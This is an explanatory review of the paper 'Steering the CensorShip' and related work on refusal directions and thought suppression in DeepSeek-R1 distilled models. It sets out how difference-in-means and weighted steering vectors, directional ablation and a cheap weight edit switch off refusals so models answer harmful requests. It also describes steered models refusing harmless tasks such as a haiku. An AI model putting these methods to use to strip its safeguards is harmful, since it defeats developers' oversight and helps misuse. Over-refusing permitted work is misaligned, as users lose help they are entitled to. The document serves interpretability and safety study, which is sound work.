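# Censorship steering vectors in reasoning models: Cyberey and Evans, "Steering the CensorShip"

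## Censorship, safety refusals and steering vectors

*Steering the CensorShip* is a 2025 paper by Hannah Cyberey and David Evans of the University of Virginia about the restrictions that developers train into large language models. Cyberey and Evans describe two directions in the models' internal activity. Pushing a model one way or the other along the first, the refusal–compliance vector, makes it refuse requests more or less often. The second concerns models derived from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. These models often skip the reasoning when a question touches on something sensitive to the Chinese government, which Cyberey and Evans call thought suppression. Pushing the models along the second direction makes them skip their reasoning or resume it.

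The preprint dates from 23 April 2025. Cyberey wrote it as a doctoral student, with Evans as one of two advisers, and Cyberey's curriculum vitae (2025) lists it at the Conference on Language Modeling that October. The code is public, as are two demos that let visitors turn the restrictions up or down. One runs a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and the other, *Refusal Censorship Steering*, runs Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

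### What counts as censorship

Cyberey and Evans use "censorship" in a neutral sense, for any trained restriction that keeps a model from giving information or views that its developer does not want given. The term therefore covers both safety refusals and political ones. A typical commercial chatbot gives a safety refusal when a user asks how to build a bomb, because its developer judged that an answer would do harm. One of the DeepSeek-derived models responds in similar words when a user asks what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. It apologises and declines, adding that it is an assistant designed to be helpful and harmless. This refusal is political, as a question about a historical date is harmless by any ordinary standard.

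One reason to group censorship with safety refusals is that the provider has power over what the model may say in both cases. In a blog post also titled *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey points out that safety training confines a model to a "safe" or "preferred" subset of outputs, and that the provider decides what belongs in the subset. Commercial interests and government policy can both influence that decision. Another reason is that a developer can train both kinds of refusal in the same way and even at the same time. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite reports that China's internet regulator requires providers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline. About half of them concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, so one dataset can train both kinds of refusal.

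Cyberey and Evans consider it largely subjective whether a restriction protects people or suppresses thought, because no universal criterion determines what is harmful, and they leave the question open. This is a sensible way to define the subject for a study of mechanisms, but a definition can't establish that refusals work the same way. Two refusals can share their wording and training method and still arise differently inside the model, and only measurements can show whether they do.

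The definition also leaves out separate software that a company offering a chatbot over the web can use to screen questions and answers without changing the model. Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced with a refusal, presumably by a filter. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues write in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that services use such filters because training alone is too unreliable to satisfy China's legal requirements. Cyberey and Evans study only the censorship that remains when somebody downloads the model and runs it outside the service.

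Censorship also occurs in models from outside China. Noels et al. (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found some censorship everywhere, mostly tailored to each provider's domestic audience.

### Activations and difference in means

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer makes two additions to each list, one that draws on the preceding tokens and one computed from the list itself. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The list that represents a token at a given layer is called its activation. Cyberey and Evans's first demo uses a model with 7 billion parameters,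 which are the numbers that training adjusts. According to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), this model has 28 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers, which comes to about 100,000 numbers per token.

An activation of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Researchers have found that many properties of a text, such as its sentiment or language, correspond to directions in that space. A steering vector is a direction added to or removed from the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour without changing its parameters.

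The usual way to find such a direction is called difference in means. Suppose each activation had just two numbers. Two harmful prompts produce (5, 4) and (7, 6), which average to (6, 5). Two harmless prompts produce (2, 2) and (4, 0), which average to (3, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives r = (3, 4), an arrow of length 5 from the harmless average to the harmful average.

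Adding r to the harmless activation (2, 2) moves it to (5, 6), in among the harmful ones. Removal takes one more step. Shrink the arrow to length 1, which gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), and work out how far an activation extends along it. For (7, 6) the answer is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 9. Subtracting 9 times r̂ leaves (1.6, −1.2), which has no extent along the arrow at all. For any activation x, the two operations are:

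- addition: x′ = x + r
- directional ablation, the name for removal: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Averaging largely cancels out differences in topic, length and phrasing within each group, so subtracting one average from the other leaves the properties that consistently separate the groups. But if two properties always occur together in the prompts, the arrow mixes them. For example, harmful prompts are mostly the ones that models refuse, so an arrow from harmless to harmful could represent harm, refusal, or a blend of the two.

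### The refusal direction of 2024

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and Cyberey and Evans start from their work. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at every layer for the few tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. Each combination of layer and token position yielded one candidate vector. They tested the candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing as little else as possible.

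They repeated this for 13 openly available chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When the researchers ablated the chosen direction at every layer and every token, refusals dropped and the models produced unsafe text. Adding the direction at a single layer increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions. For example, one Gemma model listed the benefits of yoga without the added direction, but with it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

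Arditi and colleagues also showed that editing a model's parameters can make the ablation permanent, for less than $5 of computing in a model with 70 billion parameters. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics barely changed. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently, by between 1 and 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. For Llama-2 7B, the effect on refusal also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the edited model complied 79.9 percent of the time without its default system prompt and only 22.6 percent of the time with it.

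These results are strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, since the researchers' interventions changed the behaviour both ways, but weaker evidence of what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues concede that theirs might represent "harm" or "danger" and call the paper an existence proof. The later *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts prompts by the model's response, subtracting the average activation for prompts it answered from the average for prompts it refused. This gives a direction closer to refusal, though refused prompts still tend to be harmful. Whether refusal has a single direction is now disputed. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence for families of directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for 11 categories of refusal.

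### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

Unlike the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, reasons before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started from a general model with 671 billion parameters and relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours whatever led to high scores. Part of the score depended on whether the model put its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker and gave its answer afterwards. These markers let a reader see the whole reasoning block, or see that it is empty.

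In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek added a safety score from a second model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness score covered only the final answer, but the safety score also covered the reasoning. Unsafe reasoning could therefore lower R1's score even when the final answer was safe.

R1 is too large for most laboratories to analyze internally. DeepSeek also published distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. It made them by further training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. Cyberey and Evans worked with distilled Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

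DeepSeek assembled the samples midway through R1's training, before the stage with the safety score, so that score cannot have shaped them. About 600,000 are worked problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. The other 200,000 or so cover writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and DeepSeek took some of them from the training data of its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. For simple inputs such as "hello", the samples contain no reasoning. Distilled models have therefore seen unreasoned answers for reasons unrelated to censorship, so an empty reasoning block is not by itself a sign of censorship. If the distilled models did inherit political restrictions from DeepSeek, the 200,000 general samples seem the most likely source. Qwen is another possible source of restrictions, because its developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company under the same rules.

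### A tool for dissidents, criminals and censors

Anyone who can steer a model away from political refusals can also steer it away from safety refusals. Cyberey and Evans acknowledge this in their ethics statement, where they imagine a dissident in an oppressive country using the method to reach censored information and a criminal using it to produce phishing messages. The method can also make a model refuse more often. They describe a company that serves its model over the web and adjusts the steering for each customer, with more refusals for minors and fewer for businesses under contract, much as some search engines offer safety settings. A government could order the same adjustment for a whole population.

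Cyberey and Evans nonetheless consider open publication a net benefit, because they don't want the knowledge held only by companies and governments that might use it against everyone else. They assert this more than they argue it, and they don't weigh specific harms against specific benefits. Their view has some support, since by 2025 people could already remove the refusals from a downloadable model by retraining it or with the $5 edit, so another method added little to what a criminal could do. The benefit to dissidents is also smaller than it looks. Steering saves users the expense of training their own uncensored model, but the public demos depend on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that the Chinese authorities blocked in 2023.

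Cyberey and Evans worry about a technique that undoes alignment, the training that makes models behave as their developers intend. Ball and Hackemann see the alignment methods themselves as the hazard, and accuse their own field of "unintentionally building a censor's toolkit". The methods do not determine whose intentions a model serves. A developer can filter the data from which a model first learns, which is expensive and has the deepest effect. It can train preferences or refusals into the finished model at moderate cost, or control the model as it runs with hidden instructions and filters, which is cheap and quick but has a shallow effect. Steering belongs with the last group, although Ball and Hackemann do not discuss it.

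They also define when alignment becomes misuse, which Cyberey and Evans do not. They propose that this happens when alignment violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. By this definition, the Tiananmen refusal is misuse and the bomb refusal is not. They admit that many cases in between, including hate speech, remain contested.

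Ball and Hackemann's best evidence comes from China, where rules have required generated content to conform to "socialist core values" since August 2023, and providers reportedly test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions. Their main example of a private actor is Elon Musk, who publicly promised to "fix" answers from the chatbot Grok that he disagreed with. These cases rest largely on press and policy reports. They show that censors use alignment methods but not that censors need them, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can ban a model instead.

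Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because unaligned systems would also do serious harm. They ask for disclosure of training methods, better tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that users can go elsewhere. They also present opposing views, including a libertarian one that treats jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions, as a kind of "freedom insurance", comparable to the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. Cyberey and Evans's dissident relies on this kind of insurance, but steering requires access to a model's activations. People have that access when they download DeepSeek's distilled models, but not when they use a chatbot on a company's website.

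## The refusal–compliance vector

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Cyberey and Evans instead score how strongly the model tends to refuse each prompt, then look for a direction in the activations that tracks the scores. They assume one dimension is enough, with compliance at one end and refusal at the other.

### Scoring refusal

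The refusal score runs from −1 for a prompt with which the model complies to 1 for a prompt that it refuses. To estimate it, Cyberey and Evans have the model begin its answer five times and stop each attempt after 15 tokens. They search each opening for stock phrases and grade it as follows:

- 1 for a full refusal, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", a statement that something is illegal or unethical, or a correction of the user's premise
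- 0.5 for a partial refusal, such as "As an AI" or "Please note that"
- 0 if the opening contains both a refusal phrase and a compliance phrase
- −0.5 if it contains no listed phrase, which they treat as possible compliance
- −1 for full compliance, such as "Sure", "Here are" or the start of a numbered list

The score weights each grade by the probability of its opening:

- refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

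Here x is the prompt, s is an opening, f(s) is its grade, and p(s | x) is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the opening's tokens. Suppose three of the five openings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and grades of 1, 0.5 and −1. The other two mix refusal with compliance, so they add nothing to the score, which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5.

Arditi and colleagues used a quicker estimate to choose among their candidate directions, looking only at the first token of the answer and counting tokens such as "I" as signs of refusal. But "I'm sorry" and "I'm happy to help" both begin with "I", and 15 tokens are usually enough to tell a refusal from an offer to help.

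Phrase matching still makes mistakes. It would count "There is no largest prime number", a correct answer, as a full refusal because "There is no" is on the list of full-refusal phrases. Fifteen tokens can also be too few to classify an answer. In one example from *Steering the CensorShip*, Llama-2-7B, steered towards refusal, declines to write a haiku because it is not a poet, but then writes one. The opening would count as a full refusal. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) later replaced what they call "fragile pattern-based refusal detection" with a language model that judges the answers.

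The published formula also does not rescale the five probabilities to add up to 1, so unless the code corrects for this, the score partly measures how predictable the model's wording is. Any particular 15-token opening tends to be improbable. Even if each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole opening has a probability of only about 0.21. A model that always refuses in the same words can therefore score close to 1, while one that refuses just as reliably in many different wordings might score 0.2.

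### Weighted mean difference

Cyberey and Evans next sort the prompts by score into a refusing group, above a threshold δ, and a complying group, below −δ. They average the activations of the remaining prompts to get a neutral reference point. All activations come from the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer.

At each layer, they average the refusing group's activations, measured from the neutral point and weighted by refusal score. They do the same for the complying group, shrink both results to length 1, and subtract:

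- v_refuse = Σ refusal(x) (h − h₀) / Σ refusal(x), summed over the refusing prompts
- v = v̂_refuse − v̂_comply

Here h is a prompt's activation, h₀ is the neutral average, and the hats mark vectors of length 1. Suppose a model refuses two prompts with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and their activations, measured from the neutral point, are (2, 4) and (6, 4). The ordinary average is (4, 4). The average weighted by score is (3, 4), which is closer to the prompt the model refuses more firmly. The blog post *Steering the CensorShip* justifies the weights on the grounds that a model may censor different inputs to different degrees.

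This method is closely related to difference in means. If all the weights were equal and the vectors were not rescaled, the neutral point would cancel out of the subtraction, leaving the difference between the average refused prompt and the average answered one. The larger difference from Arditi and colleagues' method is in how the prompts are sorted, because a harmful prompt that the model answers now belongs in the complying group. The two ways of sorting give nearly the same groups for a model that refuses nearly every harmful prompt and almost no harmless ones. The change should matter more for Yi-1.5-6B, which answers many of the harmful prompts in Cyberey and Evans's tests.

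Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) introduced the weighting in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* to study how models represent gender, and showed that the method also extends to racial bias. It doesn't require anyone to label the prompts by hand. According to *Steering the CensorShip*, the gender vectors found this way correlated better with bias in the models' outputs than vectors from difference in means. That is a reason to try the method on refusal, but it isn't evidence that the method works better there.

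### Choosing a layer

The procedure gives one candidate vector per layer. To choose among them, Cyberey and Evans use a separate set of prompts and work out each prompt's projection, which is how far its activation lies along the candidate vector from the neutral point:

- projection = (h − h₀) · v̂

A prompt with a positive projection lies on the refusing side, and one with a negative projection lies on the complying side. A good vector should separate the two kinds of prompt with little error, and the prompts' projections onto it should increase with their refusal scores. Cyberey and Evans measure the second property with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. They choose the layer where the correlation minus the error is largest.

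They also exclude some layers in advance, to avoid interfering with the model close to its output. The paper states that these are the layers below 80 percent of the model's depth, but the inequality sign must be reversed. All eight layers they selected lie below that mark, from layer 21 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B to layer 19 of 24 in Qwen-1.8B, and the stated reason makes sense only if they excluded the layers above it.

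### Repositioning and steering

Adding the same vector to every activation has a drawback. Some prompts already lie far on the complying side, and a further push is unnecessary and may spoil the answer. Cyberey and Evans therefore remove each activation's existing projection before they steer, which is called repositioning. Every input then starts from neutral:

- h′ = h − proj + λv*

In this formula, proj is the part of the activation that lies along the vector, measured from the neutral point. The steering vector v* is v̂ scaled to length k, and the steering coefficient λ sets the direction and strength of steering. Cyberey and Evans choose k to match the projection at which the model would fully refuse. They estimate it from the ratio of projections to refusal scores, so a prompt with a projection of 3 and a score of 0.6 would give an estimate of k = 5. With this scaling, λ = 1 corresponds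 roughly to full refusal and λ = −1 to an equal distance on the other side of the neutral point. They apply the formula to every token, including those the model generates.

With k = 5, the table shows two inputs, one leaning towards refusal with a projection of 3 and one leaning towards compliance with a projection of −4.

| Operation | Input at 3 ends at | Input at −4 ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition of −5 | −2 | −9 |
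| Repositioning only (λ = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Repositioning and steering, λ = −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Repositioning and steering, λ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Plain addition keeps the two inputs 7 apart and pushes the one that needed no steering to −9. Repositioning puts both at the same point, which makes the effect of a given λ more predictable, but the model can no longer use this direction to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one.

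Repositioning alone is similar to directional ablation but uses a different reference point. Ablation sets the component along the direction to zero in activation space, which may not be neutral between refusing and complying. If the neutral point were 10 units on the positive side of zero, ablation would move both inputs in the table to −10 relative to that point, further into compliance than λ = −1 does. If it were 10 units on the negative side, ablation would push both inputs towards refusal.

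Cyberey and Evans compute the neutral point and k only from the last tokens of prompts, but apply them to all tokens. A point that is neutral at the end of a prompt may not be neutral in the middle of a sentence.

### Results on eight models

Cyberey and Evans tested the method on eight openly available models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, from the same four model families that Arditi and colleagues used. They took about 2,200 harmful instructions from four existing collections and 2,200 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. They used 1,000 of these prompts to compute the candidate vectors and 500 to choose among them.

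Cyberey and Evans used different prompts for the evaluation. JailbreakBench covers 100 kinds of misuse, and SorryBench contains 440 unsafe instructions. XSTest has 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests look alike, to test whether models refuse too readily. They also used 300 further Alpaca instructions. Each model answered every prompt five times, with each answer limited to 256 tokens.

WildGuard, a model trained for content moderation, then estimated the probability that each answer was a refusal. The list of phrases that helped build the vectors was not used to grade them, which is a strength of the design. The table gives the average refusal probability before and after steering, with λ = −1 for the unsafe prompts and λ = 1 for the safe ones. The last column is the correlation between projections and refusal scores on the 500 selection prompts.

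| Model | JailbreakBench (λ = −1) | XSTest, unsafe (λ = −1) | XSTest, safe (λ = 1) | Alpaca (λ = 1) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.94 → 0.02 | 0.99 → 0.04 | 0.39 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.94 → 0.02 | 0.98 → 0.10 | 0.34 → 1.00 | 0.02 → 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 → 0.06 | 0.99 → 0.28 | 0.32 → 0.84 | 0.01 → 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 → 0.11 | 0.94 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.96 | 0.01 → 0.93 | 0.71 |
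| Qwen-1.8B | 0.76 → 0.03 | 0.88 → 0.02 | 0.27 → 1.00 | 0.03 → 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.94 → 0.16 | 0.92 → 0.24 | 0.18 → 1.00 | 0.02 → 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 → 0.06 | 0.89 → 0.05 | 0.04 → 0.98 | 0.01 → 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.74 → 0.14 | 0.02 → 0.64 | 0.01 → 0.69 | 0.72 |

Steering worked in both directions on every model. On SorryBench, refusal rates that had ranged from 0.44 to 0.85 fell to 0.06 or less. Cyberey and Evans write that refusal on harmful instructions dropped below 10 percent for most models. This is true on JailbreakBench and SorryBench, but on the unsafe half of XSTest only three of the eight models dropped below 10 percent. Cyberey and Evans suggest that a coefficient below −1 could reduce the remaining refusals.

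A response that isn't a refusal can still be useless, so Cyberey and Evans also used WildGuard to classify whether the answers to harmful requests were harmful. This is a reasonable measure of quality, since an evasive or garbled answer would seldom count as harmful. As they lowered λ from 1 to −1 in steps of 0.2, refusals gradually decreased and harmful answers gradually increased, which supports their claim of fine control. Near λ = 0, the average refusal probability was about 0.5, as they had predicted for a model with no signal toward refusal or compliance.

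That average is weaker evidence for the prediction than it looks. A model would average 0.5 if it were undecided about every request, but also if it firmly refused half of them and readily answered the rest. The sample outputs from Llama-2-7B give some support to the second possibility. At λ = −0.6, the model offers arguments for permitting euthanasia, which it declined to do without steering, but it refuses to help a user drive out a roommate until λ = −1. Repositioning had given both requests the same projection at the steering layer, so although the vector strongly influences refusal, other features of the request must matter too.

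### Detecting refusal and causing it

Cyberey and Evans also propose using a prompt's projection onto the vector to measure whether the model is likely to refuse, before the model writes anything. The correlations of 0.71 to 0.95 are encouraging but probably somewhat inflated, because Cyberey and Evans computed them on the same prompts they used to choose the layer, and they chose it partly for a high correlation. The prompts also came from collections of plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests, so a vector that represented only harm would correlate well with refusal. Borderline requests, like those in XSTest, would be a harder test.

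A vector that detects refusal well doesn't necessarily control it well. Llama-2-7B has the highest correlation of the eight models, yet it was the hardest to steer into refusing Alpaca instructions and still refused the most prompts in the unsafe half of XSTest when steered toward compliance. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest correlation but responded strongly to steering in both directions.

One possible explanation is the scaling. Cyberey and Evans derive k by comparing projections with refusal scores, which can be too low when a model varies the wording of its refusals. Low scores make k too large, so λ = 1 would steer that model more strongly than intended. A model that refuses in set phrases would get a more accurate k and weaker steering. If Llama-2-7B is such a model, its vector may be as good as the others, and a larger coefficient would show this. Either way, the same λ may not steer two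 models equally strongly.

It is also uncertain what the vector represents, as it was for Arditi and colleagues. At λ = 1, Llama-2-7B refuses to write a haiku on the grounds that it cannot promote violence, hate or discrimination. When asked for a blog post about talking to strangers, it responds that approaching them without their consent is unethical. Perhaps the vector makes the model treat harmless requests as harmful. But the model may also be producing the kind of excuse that usually follows "I cannot" in its training data, in which case the vector might represent only refusal. Sorting prompts by whether the model refuses them doesn't settle this, because nearly all the refused prompts are harmful.

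The preprint does not compare the new method with difference in means or directional ablation on the same models and prompts, so it is unclear how much the method adds. The weights, the neutral point and repositioning could each explain the results, or a simpler vector might have done as well. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, who tested knowledge and mathematics, Cyberey and Evans did not test whether steered models keep their general abilities. This omission matters because they introduced repositioning partly to protect the quality of answers, and WildGuard does not check whether an answer is correct.

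The results also cover only part of what Cyberey and Evans call censorship. They built the vectors from harmful and harmless requests, and the tests mainly measured safety refusals. Four of the eight models come from Chinese developers, but this experiment did not include the questions about Tiananmen or Taiwan on which those developers face legal requirements. Cyberey and Evans studied such questions in the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where they adapted the method to a different signal.

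## Thought suppression in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

The eight models in the previous experiment answer directly, so any censorship can appear only in the answer. In DeepSeek's distilled models, it can also appear in the reasoning block. Cyberey and Evans use "thought suppression" to mean that the model puts only a blank line between the opening and closing markers, then answers immediately. The term describes only the empty block, not a thought that the model had and held back.

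### Empty reasoning, refusals and omissions

Refusal occurs in the answer, so it can happen with or without thought suppression. The distilled 7B model reasons about its guidelines for two paragraphs before refusing to write a graphic scene of violence. When asked what would follow if China invaded Taiwan, the 32B model leaves its thinking block empty but does not refuse. It writes that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times and that there is no "Taiwan issue". This is a state-aligned answer, which repeats the government's position instead of giving the information requested.

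R1 can also leave information that appears in its reasoning out of its answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used DeepSeek's own online service to ask the full R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 topics taken from articles censored in China. Twelve topics produced an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, the reasoning contained keywords from the prompt but the answer contained none. This is almost the reverse of thought suppression, because a user who opens the reasoning can read what the answer leaves out.

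Counting keywords is a crude test, since an answer can discuss an event in other words. Qiu and colleagues therefore also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have produced. Compared with that output, R1's real answers often lacked words such as "objective" and "transparency". But V3 received only the reasoning, so it may have reviewed that text instead of answering the question. This would explain why the missing words also included "comment" and "suggestion".

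### How often the models skip their reasoning

Cyberey and Evans tested their three distilled Qwen models on 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 that researchers expected the Chinese Communist Party to object to. Each prompt ended right after the opening marker, so the model could begin reasoning or not. They generated one response per prompt and searched the answers for the same refusal phrases as before. The last column of the table is the fourth minus the fifth.

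| Model | Prompts | Refused (%) | No reasoning (%) | Both (%) | No reasoning, no refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Harmful | 6.63 | 1.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Harmless | 1.60 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 1.5B | Sensitive | 24.95 | 59.79 | 24.81 | 34.98 |
| 7B | Harmful | 23.00 | 5.07 | 4.29 | 0.78 |
| 7B | Harmless | 2.00 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 7B | Sensitive | 32.44 | 75.26 | 31.48 | 43.78 |
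| 32B | Harmful | 25.73 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 0.39 |
| 32B | Harmless | 1.80 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| 32B | Sensitive | 43.57 | 74.78 | 41.58 | 33.20 |

The models skipped their reasoning on 60 to 75 percent of the politically sensitive prompts and on about 5 percent or less of the others. They skipped it before at least 95 percent of their refusals on sensitive prompts, compared with 10 to 19 percent of their refusals on harmful prompts.

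Many sensitive prompts led to an empty thinking block and no refusal phrase. Cyberey and Evans put the share at more than 44 percent, but their figures give 43.78 percent for the 7B model and about a third for the other two. They observe that these answers often resemble government statements, but they give examples rather than a count. The topic seems to influence the type of response. Prompts about Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen protests mostly led to refusals, while prompts about the status of Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang mostly led to answers without a refusal. This may be because the Chinese government has an official position to repeat on Taiwan but prefers not to discuss Tiananmen.

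Cyberey and Evans also infer that DeepSeek gave political topics priority over safety. The refusal rates support this only weakly because of where the sensitive prompts came from. One of the two collections contains only prompts that an earlier Qwen model had refused, which probably raises the rate for models built on Qwen. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83 percent of the other collection, since many of its prompts are unsafe by ordinary standards. Harmfulness can't explain the empty blocks, though, because plainly harmful prompts rarely produced them.

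### Conflicting results

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in the distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In a balanced set of 300 responses, 96 percent of the refusals had an empty reasoning block. But an empty block by itself is a poor sign of refusal, because only 60 percent of the responses with one were refusals. If half of the 300 were refusals, about 144 of the 150 refusals and about 96 of the 150 other responses lacked reasoning. Those other responses included harmless answers of three sentences or fewer and longer answers that followed the party's position.

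Naseh and colleagues found far less censorship in the distilled models than Cyberey and Evans did. They collected 10,030 prompts that the full R1 censors but three other models do not. R1 left its reasoning empty on all of them, which was part of the study's definition of censorship, and 97.3 percent of its answers were state-aligned while 2.7 percent were refusals. The six distilled models censored only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of the same prompts. The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because both studies asked many questions about Taiwan and Tiananmen.

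A more likely explanation is how the reasoning block began. In *Update README.md*, a change to its usage notes, DeepSeek reports that R1 models tend to skip their reasoning on "certain queries", and that this can harm performance. It advises users to start every output with the opening marker followed by a single line break. A model that starts this way is already past the point where it would normally leave the block empty. If Naseh and colleagues ran the distilled models this way, nearly all the suppression would disappear. The few censored responses they found fit this explanation. In most of them, the model wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, and then refused. In one, it introduced itself as an AI assistant inside the reasoning block and then declined to discuss Tiananmen.

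The same explanation might account for why Qiu and colleagues found reasoning on the topic in every reply that was not blocked or empty. They suggest instead that Naseh and colleagues had higher censorship rates because the latter tested distilled models with stricter moderation. This has the results backwards, since the high rates came from the full R1.

### A score from one token

Double and single line breaks are separate tokens in these models' vocabulary. A double line break right after the opening marker means that the model is about to close the block, and a single one means that reasoning will follow. Cyberey and Evans use this to define a thought suppression score:

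- score(x) = p(double line break | x) − p(single line break | x)

Both probabilities are for the first token of the reasoning block. If the model gives the double break a probability of 0.90 and the single break 0.06, the score is 0.84. A score of 1 means suppression is certain, and −1 means reasoning is certain.

Thought suppression can be measured much more cleanly than refusal, whose score depends on sampled openings and a list of phrases. Whether the model skips reasoning depends on which of two known tokens it picks at one known position, and it computes both probabilities exactly before it writes anything.

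To find the vector, Cyberey and Evans repeated the procedure for the refusal–compliance vector, weighting by the suppression score. They used 1,800 harmful, harmless and sensitive prompts to compute candidate vectors and 1,000 to choose among them. They evaluated the 7B model's vector on about 2,200 other prompts. The prompts' projections onto this vector correlated with suppression scores more strongly than projections onto the refusal–compliance vector had correlated with refusal scores. Sensitive prompts had the highest projections on average, followed by harmful and then harmless ones.

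Despite the high correlation, the vector could represent the prompts' topic as much as the skipping of the reasoning, because most of the high-scoring prompts presumably concerned Chinese politics and most of the low-scoring ones did not. A better test would be whether the vector predicts suppression among sensitive prompts alone, or among harmless prompts that the model answers without reasoning.

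### Steering the 7B model

Cyberey and Evans applied the vector with the same repositioning and steering coefficient as before. Negative values of λ made the single line break more probable, and positive values made the double one more probable. At λ = 0, the two had roughly equal probabilities on average. The vector therefore controls whether the 7B model starts to reason. They did not run this test on the other two models, and they gave a few examples of steering leading to an accurate answer but did not count how often it did.

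The first is the question about 4 June 1989, which the unsteered 7B model declines to answer. At λ = −1.6, it describes pro-democracy demonstrations by students and workers that the government put down by force, with many casualties. This answer is far more informative than the refusal but not reliable. It dates the start of the protests to 4 June, although they began in April, and mentions tear gas, rubber bullets and tanks but not that soldiers fired live ammunition at civilians.

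For the second example, Cyberey and Evans asked the model for persuasive arguments that Taiwan should break from China. The unsteered model skips its reasoning and recites the One-China principle. At λ = −0.5 it reasons, but its talking points include Taiwan's ancient history as Chinese territory and a proposal to make the island a special province of China. At λ = −1.5 it argues for independence.

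The reasoning for that last answer includes the false claim that Taiwan gained international recognition as an independent nation in 1971, the year the United Nations transferred China's seat from the government in Taiwan to the one in Beijing. Cyberey and Evans take the answer to show that the model recognises Taiwan as independent. But the same reasoning also includes the statement that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory, and the prompt asked for a one-sided case, so the model may just have been doing the task better.

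The change between −0.5 and −1.5 may mean that the vector affects what the model writes after it starts reasoning, as well as whether it starts. It could do both because the steering applies to every token. If it affected only whether reasoning starts, stronger steering should make no difference after that point. With only one published output per setting, the change could also be chance.

The third request is for code words that would get criticism of Xi Jinping past online censors, based on his critics' nickname for him, Winnie the Pooh. At λ = −1.5 the model reasons at length, decides that its guidelines forbid helping, and refuses. The blog post *Steering the CensorShip* reports that a larger coefficient gets around this refusal. At λ = −2.5 the model stops refusing, but it abandons the code words and suggests jokes about baking. Removing thought suppression can therefore leave a second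 kind of censorship in place, in which the model reasons its way to a refusal.

### The simpler alternative

DeepSeek advises starting with a single line break, which acts on the same token whose probability the vector changes. This doesn't require access to activations or finding a vector. Cyberey and Evans cite the advice but don't compare steering with it, so their results don't show that steering restores answers better.

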